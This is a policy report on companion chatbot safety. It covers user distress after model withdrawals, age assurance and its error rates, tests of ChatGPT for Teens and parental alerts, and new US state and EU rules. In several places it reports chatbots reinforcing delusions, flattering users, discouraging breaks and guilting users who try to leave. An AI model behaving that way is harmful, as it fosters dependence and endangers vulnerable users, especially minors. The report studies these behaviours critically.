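An operator can also protect users by removing a risky model, character or feature. But users may grieve for it, as Replika's users did when the company removed erotic role-play. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with a chatbot. Safety or legal compliance was a reason in half of them. In 20 cases the company didn't warn users adequately, and in 22 it offered no practical help with the change.

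For 19 of these cases, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities about the affected products. They compared the 90 days before each change with the two weeks after it, and used three unrelated communities to account for wider trends. Software labelled each post for signs of distress. After a typical change, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal expression by 11.5%.

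These are modest increases in how often people wrote about distress. For example, if 2% of posts had shown suicidal expression before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would raise the share to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal expression is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. The study can't show that anyone attempted suicide because of a change. It probably also overrepresents controversial cases, because most were included only if they had caused a documented backlash.

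When a company removed something that users' relationship with a chatbot depended on, such as a particular model or romantic role-play, the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 46% more than after other changes. When the company offered no help with the transition, the odds of loneliness rose by about 49% more. Some of the distress faded over the following days.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o shows why such decisions are difficult. Some users felt its loss, but keeping it unchanged would have left others exposed to a known risk. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed users' access to the older model. Many protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and some described losing a friend or companion. Yet most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, and newer models reinforce delusions much less often.

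Companies can make such a withdrawal less painful. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive interaction with an AI reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were strongly attached. They recommend clear notice, temporary access to the old version where that is safe, and a way to save conversations. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations when it shifted to business products. If the risk is urgent, a company may have to withdraw a model with little notice, but it can still explain the decision and let people keep their conversations.

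## How can a service tell who is a child, and what should follow?

Some safeguards, such as alerts to parents, apply only to minors, so an operator has to work out which users are minors. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Every method misses some minors or restricts some adults, and how much those mistakes matter depends on how the operator treats users it judges to be under 18.

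### Asking, checking and guessing

The simplest method is to ask users their age. ChatGPT does this at sign-up, and a 12-year-old who claims to be 19 gets an adult account.

Identity documents are much more reliable. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie to show that it is theirs. Or a bank or government agency that already knows the user's age can confirm it. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, rate both approaches highly for reliability, but warn that whoever checks a document learns far more than the user's age and might leak that information. Some adults and many younger teenagers also have no documents, and a teenager might borrow a parent's.

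Facial estimation software guesses a user's age from a selfie or video, so the user needs no document. It is least accurate for teenagers, the group whose ages matter most here. In 2024 tests by the US standards agency NIST, even the best algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average, according to Lueks and colleagues. Some systems are less accurate for women and people of colour, and teenagers have reportedly fooled some with photographs of older people.

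Other systems predict age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that bases its prediction on how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses ChatGPT, and the age they gave. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its teenage protections, which an adult can remove by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. The system can keep predicting age for as long as the account exists, so an older brother's help at sign-up isn't enough to defeat it. But a new account provides little data, and behaviour rarely distinguishes a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Prediction also gives operators a reason to collect more data about everyone.

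### California's age signal and the browser gap

California's Digital Age Assurance Act has the phone tell the app how old its user is. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, describe how this works:

1. The operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account on the device.
2. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request an age signal.
3. The signal gives one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
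4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

This system doesn't cover use through a web browser, because only downloading or opening the chatbot's app triggers the request. The operator still knows a 14-year-old's age bracket if she signs in on the web to an account that already records it, but not if she opens a new account there.

For these cases, California's new chatbot law instead requires the operator to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. The state's proposed rules would accept facial estimation, government identification or cryptographic proof, but not self-declaration. This is slightly inconsistent, since the signal from a phone may itself depend on an age somebody typed in during setup.

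Cryptographic proof of age can work in a browser as well as an app. The user proves their age once to a trusted body, which puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a chatbot service requests proof of age, the phone sends proof that the user is over 18, which the operator can verify without learning their name or date of birth. In an Australian study cited by Lueks and colleagues, people of all ages were more comfortable with this kind of token than with any other method. However, getting the credential still requires a document or an organisation that can vouch for the user, and an adult can lend a child their phone.

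### What the errors do to a million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its age check correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

| | Restricted | Not restricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The check misses 10,000 minors, and a third of the people it restricts are adults. As with crisis detectors, the share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged grows when the group being detected is rarer. If only 20,000 of the users were minors, nearly three-quarters of those restricted would be adults.

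Appeals mostly help adults who were mistaken for teenagers. They have a reason to send a selfie to prove their age, while a minor whom the check missed has no reason to complain. A teenager can also misuse the appeal. Malwarebytes points out in *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* that anyone who passes as an adult leaves ChatGPT's teenage version entirely.

### Published error rates

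The error rates of real systems are hard to compare because they measure different things. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers tests of facial age estimation from May 2026. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes a figure for Yoti, a large age-estimation company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report about ChatGPT.

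| System | What the figure measures | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog, facial estimation | Minors judged to be over 25 | 1.7% | Biometric Update |
| Onfido, facial estimation | People old enough to pass but judged too young | 6.0% of females, 12.8% of males | Biometric Update |
| Yoti, facial estimation | Ages 13 to 17 correctly classified | 99.3% | ITIF |
| OpenAI, prediction from behaviour | Minors judged to be adults | About 12% at times | The Decoder |

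The figure for Dermalog is low partly because the test has a high threshold. NIST's "Challenge 25" lets through only people who appear to be over 25, and *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) calculates the error for those aged 14 to 17. Recognising a 16-year-old as under 25 is much easier than recognising them as under 18. The high threshold protects minors whom the software takes for 20, but most 21-year-olds would have to prove their age in another way. Yoti's figure also depends on the threshold, which ITIF does not give.

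OpenAI's 12% error rate is close to the 10% in the example, but it applies on a far larger scale. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so that rate would give roughly 12 million of them the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, in which ChatGPT gave adults the teenage version, but gives no figure for how often this happened.

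Testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger ChatGPT's age prediction by registering several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sending about 1,000 messages over seven days on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, none of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it in its replies. A week may be too short for a system that looks for patterns over time, but the system shouldn't need to wait for a pattern when a user says outright that she is 13.

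### Shutting minors out

An operator that identifies a user as a minor can exclude them. In April 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* called for companion apps such as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika to be off limits to under-18s. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s later that year.

An operator that excludes minors doesn't have to take on the difficult job of making a companion safe for a 14-year-old. In California, it also avoids most of the new law's duties, as Eichen and Leong explain. But exclusion makes mistakes in the age check more harmful. A minor who passes as an adult gets the full adult product, and an adult mistaken for a minor may lose a companion they have talked to for years.

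### A separate version for teenagers

OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features within ChatGPT that it launched on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT applies them automatically to users who give an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system judges to be under 18. For these users, ChatGPT limits sensitive content, gives reminders to take breaks and offers a mode that guides them through homework. It is not supposed to use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

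The Youth AI Safety Institute sent more than 4,000 messages to ChatGPT, about half before the launch and half after. Psychiatrists had identified 201 of the mental health messages as needing a referral to help. The table shows how ChatGPT's replies to these messages changed on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
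| Named any crisis line, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asked at least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The loss of questions is probably the most worrying change, because ChatGPT had used many of them to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT consistently refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play. But it still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same answer it had given before the launch.

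The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urges OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work. The two rounds of tests took place weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model may explain some of the differences between them. The assessment discloses that makers of some of the products the institute tests help to fund it, but says the institute keeps full editorial control.

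### Parental controls and alerts

A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, change some settings and receive alerts about serious risks. Teenagers decide whether to link the accounts and can unlink them at any time. They can also get around the blocked hours by changing the time zone on their device.

To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new linked accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations of up to an hour. No alerts arrived. OpenAI told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked. This may explain some of the failures, but some accounts had been linked for longer.

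Testers did receive four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another three days after. The two sent after the launch arrived within an hour of the relevant messages. Alerts may therefore have become faster, but parents can't assume a child is safe just because they haven't received one.

Many parents never turn on parental controls. Lueks and colleagues cite a survey in which about 47% of parents fully used the controls on their children's smartphones. In another survey, only about one in five used controls on chat services. Some parents find the settings confusing, while others trust their children or don't want to intrude on their privacy.

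There is little evidence that parental controls help when parents do use them, and most of it concerns social media. An internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents found that supervision tools had little measurable effect on compulsive use. The survey could have missed a benefit, because parents may turn to controls when a child already has a problem. Other research suggests that talking with teenagers about what they do online works better than technical restrictions alone. Nobody has yet shown that parental controls on chatbots reduce emotional overreliance or self-harm.

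### Privacy and adults' access to lawful speech

An operator has to check adults' ages too in order to identify minors. In US surveys cited by Lueks and colleagues, 71% of adults favoured age checks for social media accounts, but two-thirds were uncomfortable with uploading a government ID to a social media company. Their caution is reasonable, especially with chatbots, because a leak could link someone's legal name to years of messages about illness or suicidal thoughts.

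Cryptographic proof of age answers much of this objection because the operator never sees the document. If a service predicts age from behaviour instead, most users don't have to show documents, but the service has to analyse everyone's activity. In one study, only 16% of Australian adults were comfortable with that.

ITIF also argues that bans for minors can cut adults off from lawful speech if they can't prove their age or won't give up their anonymity. In the United States, this could violate the First Amendment. The objection is strongest against bans, because an adult who is mistaken for a minor and given a restricted version can still discuss most subjects, though ChatGPT may refuse to help a novelist write a violent scene.

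### Teenagers who cannot safely involve a parent

Some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they can't confide in their parents. A gay teenager may fear how his family would react, and another teenager may want to talk about a parent's violence. Requiring a parent's consent could prevent these conversations, and alerting a parent to them could put the teenager in danger.

An alert to a parent can reach the person who is harming the child, as the institute's own test shows. One of its invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. The institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure, but if her father held the linked account, the alert would have gone to him. Operators could let teenagers name another trusted adult, as ChatGPT already lets adult users do. When the danger is imminent, California's law also lets operators choose between notifying a linked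 parent and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

### Moving to a less careful chatbot

If one service turns a teenager away, they can try another, including a companion built on one of the free models that respond badly to distress. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company replied that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. If the company is right, keeping teenagers off ChatGPT could leave some of them worse off.

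When access becomes harder, some teenagers will stop using chatbots, and nobody knows how many would move to other services instead. The risk that they will move is a better argument for holding every operator to the same rules than for exempting the largest ones. It is also a reason for general-purpose chatbots, which teenagers use for schoolwork as well as company, to offer them a restricted version rather than exclude them. The case for exclusion is stronger for apps whose main purpose is simulated romance.

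### A child flag set by parents

Instead of checking everyone's age, ITIF proposes that Congress require operating systems to offer an optional "child flag", which a parent could turn on when setting up a device or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it was on. Adults would not have to prove their age, and parents would need to set the flag only once per device.

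Because websites would also have to check for the flag, the proposal would close the browser gap in California's system. But it would protect only children whose parents turn the flag on. If parents did this about as often as they fully use smartphone controls, more than half of children would have no flag. A teenager could also avoid the flag by using an old phone or a friend's laptop.

If devices sold for children had the flag on by default, it would reach more children, though many teenagers use ordinary phones. A chatbot could respond to the flag by switching to a restricted version instead of blocking the user, which would do less harm when an adult borrows a child's tablet.

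## What do the new US chatbot laws require?

Companies adopted most of the safeguards described so far voluntarily, but state legislatures have now made some of them compulsory. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, count 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026, and Hawaii was about to become the 12th. The Virginia commission's figure of 16 is higher, probably because it includes laws on narrower subjects.

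The laws share three requirements: operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human, respond to suicidal thoughts and give minors extra protection. They differ in which products they cover and in whether operators must prevent bad replies altogether or only make a reasonable attempt to.

### California's first law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It also bars them from letting a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details online.

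If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging sexual conduct. It must also remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours during continuous use, so the law doesn't require a reminder for a teenager who chats for two hours every night.

From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This will be more than most companies publish now, but it won't measure how many people the referrals helped. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

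### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 but promised to work on another, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, then worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure. They paused the measure after child-safety groups and others criticised it and the decision to bypass the legislature. Newsom signed the replacement, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026.

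The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that chose the second option would have to limit a 40-year-old to two hours a day until it actually knew that the user was an adult.

Most duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that allow minors to use their chatbots. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, these operators must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, as well as invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find, and keep a record of them.

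Several settings must protect children by default, and only a parent can change them:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than an hour.
- A child can spend no more than two hours a day with the operator's companion chatbots.

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay locked. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator can leave memory on for them if it has effective controls against reinforcing risky topics. The chatbot may use information needed to keep a child of any age safe, so the law appears to allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries.

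Operators must also take "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. Some, such as encouraging self-harm or producing sexual material, are directly harmful. Others match the causes of attachment that researchers have identified: claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, praising a child excessively, discouraging breaks and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support.

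When a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the operator must alert a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line. It should not alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

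Independent auditors will check compliance, but operators with a chatbot already on the market have until January 2029 to complete the first audit, and those with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit until 2032. The later date probably applies to most companies that sell only companion chatbots, even though the concerns about attachment are strongest for their products. The full audit reports will stay confidential, although operators must publish summaries.

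Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's protections for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the stronger ones don't begin until July. From the text, it seems California won't require break reminders for minors during those six months.

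### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans 12 features unless the operator has used an accepted method to establish that the user is an adult:

1. Output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions.
2. Output implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure.
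3. Output framed as its personal opinion or as an emotional appeal.
4. Flattery or sycophancy.
5. Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions.
6. Use of health information or other personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.
7. Deception of minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature.
8. Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general identifies it in regulations.
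9. Output that promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encouragement to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help.
11. Output that puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails.
12. Sexually explicit output or child sexual abuse material.

California requires reasonable measures against bad chatbot behaviour, whereas New York bans providing a feature that produces such output "at any point" in an interaction. On a strict reading, one flattering reply could break the New York law. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter anyone, so the law's effect will depend largely on how the attorney general enforces it. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, finds it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (quoted in LaCasse,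 *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

The rule on memory could also work against safety. Unlike California's rule, it makes no exception for information that protects the user. If a 15-year-old mentions suicide on Monday and the chatbot draws on this on Thursday to answer more carefully, it appears to be using a banned feature. The fifth ban might similarly make a chatbot less likely to ask whether a teenager who has only hinted at distress is all right.

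The bill's first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and let injured users sue. If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves and they did, courts would have presumed that the chatbot had contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators removed all of this, but they made the rule on flattery stricter, since the first version banned flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety.

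The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

### Washington's manipulative techniques

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It protects adults more than the New York law does. Operators must notify every user at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours (every hour for minors), that the chatbot is not human. They must also have a crisis protocol that covers eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm, and must publish the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous year.

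When the operator knows a user is a minor, or has aimed the chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures against eight techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship. The chatbot should not:

- prompt the user to return for emotional support or company
- give excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitate a romantic partner
- simulate distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
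- produce output designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance on it
- encourage minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- make statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to return often
- ask for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

The fourth item covers companions that make users feel guilty for leaving, but probably not the more effective "one more thing" line. The item on breaks might cover that line, but only if the line was "designed to" keep the user there. Three of the eight items contain the words "designed to", and a company could argue that nobody designed a reply the model had learned to give.

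A violation of Washington's law counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection act. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) notes that this law, too, lets private individuals sue.

### Colorado and other states

Colorado's law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers public services that mainly simulate human conversation. From 1 January 2027, operators must estimate users' ages, and they may not give known minors points or rewards that encourage engagement, such as the daily rewards that several companion apps offer.

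Operators must also take technically feasible measures to prevent statements that simulate emotional dependence. The Colorado House Democrats say this covers false claims to be human, romantic or sexual conversation, and role-play with a minor.

Colorado's law requires operators to tell users of all ages that they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. Annual reports begin in July 2027, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), and the state will publish them. These reports could be more informative than California's because the Colorado Attorney General's office can require any further figures it needs to judge whether the safeguards work, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office published draft rules in August 2026 and took comments until late October.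 The penalty is $1,000 per violation with no overall cap, according to the advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026).

Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on the same day, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Oregon's law lets users sue for fixed damages. Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island and Hawaii have also passed laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. Utah's 2026 bill failed in the legislature.

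### Limits on AI therapy

Some states regulate the services chatbots offer rather than the relationships users form with them. In 2025, Illinois and Nevada passed laws on the use of AI in licensed mental health care, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Maine went further in 2026, barring anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it, according to JD Supra.

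Colorado passed a separate law on psychotherapy in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* requires therapists to inform clients in writing before using AI to record or transcribe a session. The General Assembly's official summary, *HB26 1195* (2026), lists exemptions for self-help, coaching, guided meditation and journaling tools, and for products that the federal Food and Drug Administration regulates.

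Those exemptions keep useful tools available, but, as with professional licensing, whether an app is exempt may depend largely on whether it calls its service "coaching" or "therapy". California avoids this problem for children because Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent any companion chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child unless it is a regulated medical device.

### How definitions decide whether ChatGPT is covered

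None of the main laws depends on whether a company calls its product a companion. California's law covers systems that give adaptive, human-like replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Because this definition is based on what a chatbot can do, Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots, particularly those that can remember a user's past conversations.

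Washington's definition leaves out social needs, so it covers any chatbot that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship. New York's law also drops the relationship requirement. It covers any generative AI system with a language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which plainly includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to this wording in an earlier version of the bill. It pointed out that the state's 2025 companion law covers only systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The new definition is far broader, as the council says, but a narrow one would not protect teenagers who use ChatGPT as a companion.

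The exemptions also matter, and they differ by state. Suppose a shop builds its customer service bot on a general-purpose model, and the bot will also discuss a customer's divorce. California exempts bots used only for customer service, so the shop might argue that customer service is the bot's only real use. New York exempts a customer service bot only if it cannot respond on other topics, so the shop would not qualify. Washington's exemption does not cover a bot that sustains a relationship and provokes emotional responses. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that Washington's law could apply to ordinary companies as their chatbots become more conversational.

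The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* exempted chat features inside other software if those features are not designed to simulate companionship or encourage emotional dependence. The full Senate then amended the bill further.

### Applying two laws to one chatbot

Fern is a hypothetical chatbot that helps students with homework and answers everyday questions. It has a cheerful persona, remembers past conversations and sends notifications. Its maker has annual revenue of $40 million and has never called Fern a companion.

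New York's law clearly covers Fern, because the chatbot gives ongoing, adaptive replies and will talk about more than homework. California's probably does too, since Fern can comfort a lonely student and continue the conversation the next day. If the company removed Fern's memory, it might be able to argue that California's law doesn't apply, but New York's still would.

**Age.** In California, the company can use the age signal from a student's phone, but it needs another way to check the age of students who use the website. In New York, unless state regulations change this, it must offer at least two methods, one of which doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The company can accept a user's own statement of their age only if they say they are a minor. In either state, it could avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's version.

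Suppose the company learns that a user is 16 and has no parent's account linked to hers. The laws would treat Fern's features differently.

| What Fern does | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Brings up the anxiety she mentioned last week | Off by default unless Fern has effective controls for risky topics | Banned |
| Sends a notification inviting her back | Off, and only a linked parent can change this | No general ban on notifications, but an emotional appeal is banned |
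| Says it has missed her | Company must take reasonable measures against it | Banned |
| Calls a mediocre essay brilliant | Company must take reasonable measures against it | Banned |
| Asks, unprompted, how she is feeling | Allowed | Banned |
| Chats with her for three hours without a break | Stops after one hour | Allowed |

**Crisis.** If she writes that she plans to kill herself tonight, California requires Fern to refer her to a crisis service and give her a direct way to reach one, because there is no linked parent to notify. New York's new law forbids Fern from encouraging her to do it but doesn't require a referral. New York's 2025 law requires a crisis protocol, but its narrower definition of the chatbots it covers may not include a homework helper.

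**Checks before release.** California requires the company to complete a risk assessment before launching a substantially modified version of Fern and to publish a child safety policy. The company's revenue is low enough to exempt it from audits until 2032. New York requires neither an assessment nor an audit.

**Penalties.** If the company negligently left notifications on for 4,000 Californian children, the maximum penalty would be $20 million, or half its annual revenue. New York's law does not define what counts as one violation, which might be a user, a feature or a reply. If Fern flattered 4,000 New York teenagers and a court counted one violation for each teenager, the maximum would be $100 million. A court could impose far less in either case, but the uncertainty alone might lead a small company to exclude minors.

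### The main state laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs; all users, with extra duties for known minors | Notice where users could be misled; crisis protocol; break reminders for minors | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 2026 |
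| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Same chatbots; minors, and everyone if the operator does not determine age | Risk assessment; protective defaults; crisis response; audits | Public prosecutors; harmed children | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 |
| New York S9051B | Nearly all generative AI chatbots; everyone not shown to be an adult | None of the 12 banned features | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | January 2027 |
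| Washington HB 2225 | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship; all users, with extra duties for minors | Repeated notices; crisis protocol; measures against eight manipulative techniques | Attorney general; injured users | Remedies under the consumer protection act | January 2027 |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | Public services that mainly simulate conversation; all users, with extra duties for known minors | Age estimation; notices; crisis protocol; no engagement rewards for minors; annual reports | Attorney general | $1,000 per violation | January 2027 |

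### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by 28 October 2026, when LaCasse described the states as acting "in lieu of federal action". Two Senate bills from autumn 2025 show what a national law might look like.

The GUARD Act, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify every user's age. As introduced, it also set criminal fines of up to $100,000 for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Jon Husted's CHAT Act would instead let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent, and would require operators to tell the parent immediately if a conversation involved suicidal thoughts. Unlike Adam's Law, that rule could alert a parent whom the child has good reason to fear.

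The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. If that happens to H.R. 7985, the bill on chatbots that imply they hold a professional licence, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and what they tell parents.

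The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry therefore imposes no safety duties on the companies, though the agency can use what it learns to bring cases later. The inquiry may be most valuable for the information it collects, because the companies hold data on crisis alerts and heavy use that researchers can't get. But such studies can take years. The FTC began a similar inquiry into social media and video streaming in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

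### Attempts to override state law

AI companies would find one national rule easier to follow than a dozen state ones, and some federal politicians want federal law to override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then turned to an executive order, which in December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Secretary to publish a list of onerous state laws by 11 March 2026, as JD Supra notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the states' rules remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

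The order also called for a proposed national law, which should not override state protections for children. Rules for minors are therefore politically safer than rules for adults, such as Washington's requirement for a notice every three hours. But the exception does not apply to the task force, so the federal government could still challenge a children's law in court. The threat did not deter California or New York, which both passed their strictest chatbot laws after the order.

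## How do Europe, Britain, China and Australia regulate companion chatbots?

China is the only one of these four jurisdictions with rules written specifically for companion chatbots. The European Union relies on general laws on AI, consumer protection and personal data. Britain and Australia started from laws on harmful online content, and Australia has just added a broader duty to protect users.

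### What the EU's AI Act bans

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has no category for companion chatbots. Two bans in its Article 5, in force since February 2025, come closest. To prove unlawful manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
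3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies when a system exploits a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, even without a manipulative technique. The regulator must again show distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. National authorities enforce both bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

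Suppose a widower starts talking to a companion chatbot a month after his wife's death. Over the next year he talks to it longer each evening, turns down invitations and sees less of his daughter. To prove manipulation, a regulator would have to identify a decision that the chatbot distorted, but he made hundreds of small decisions, each reasonable on its own. The regulator would also have to show that he would have chosen differently without the chatbot, but bereaved people often withdraw anyway. The ban on exploiting vulnerability might not cover him, because grief is not clearly a disability or a "specific social or economic situation".

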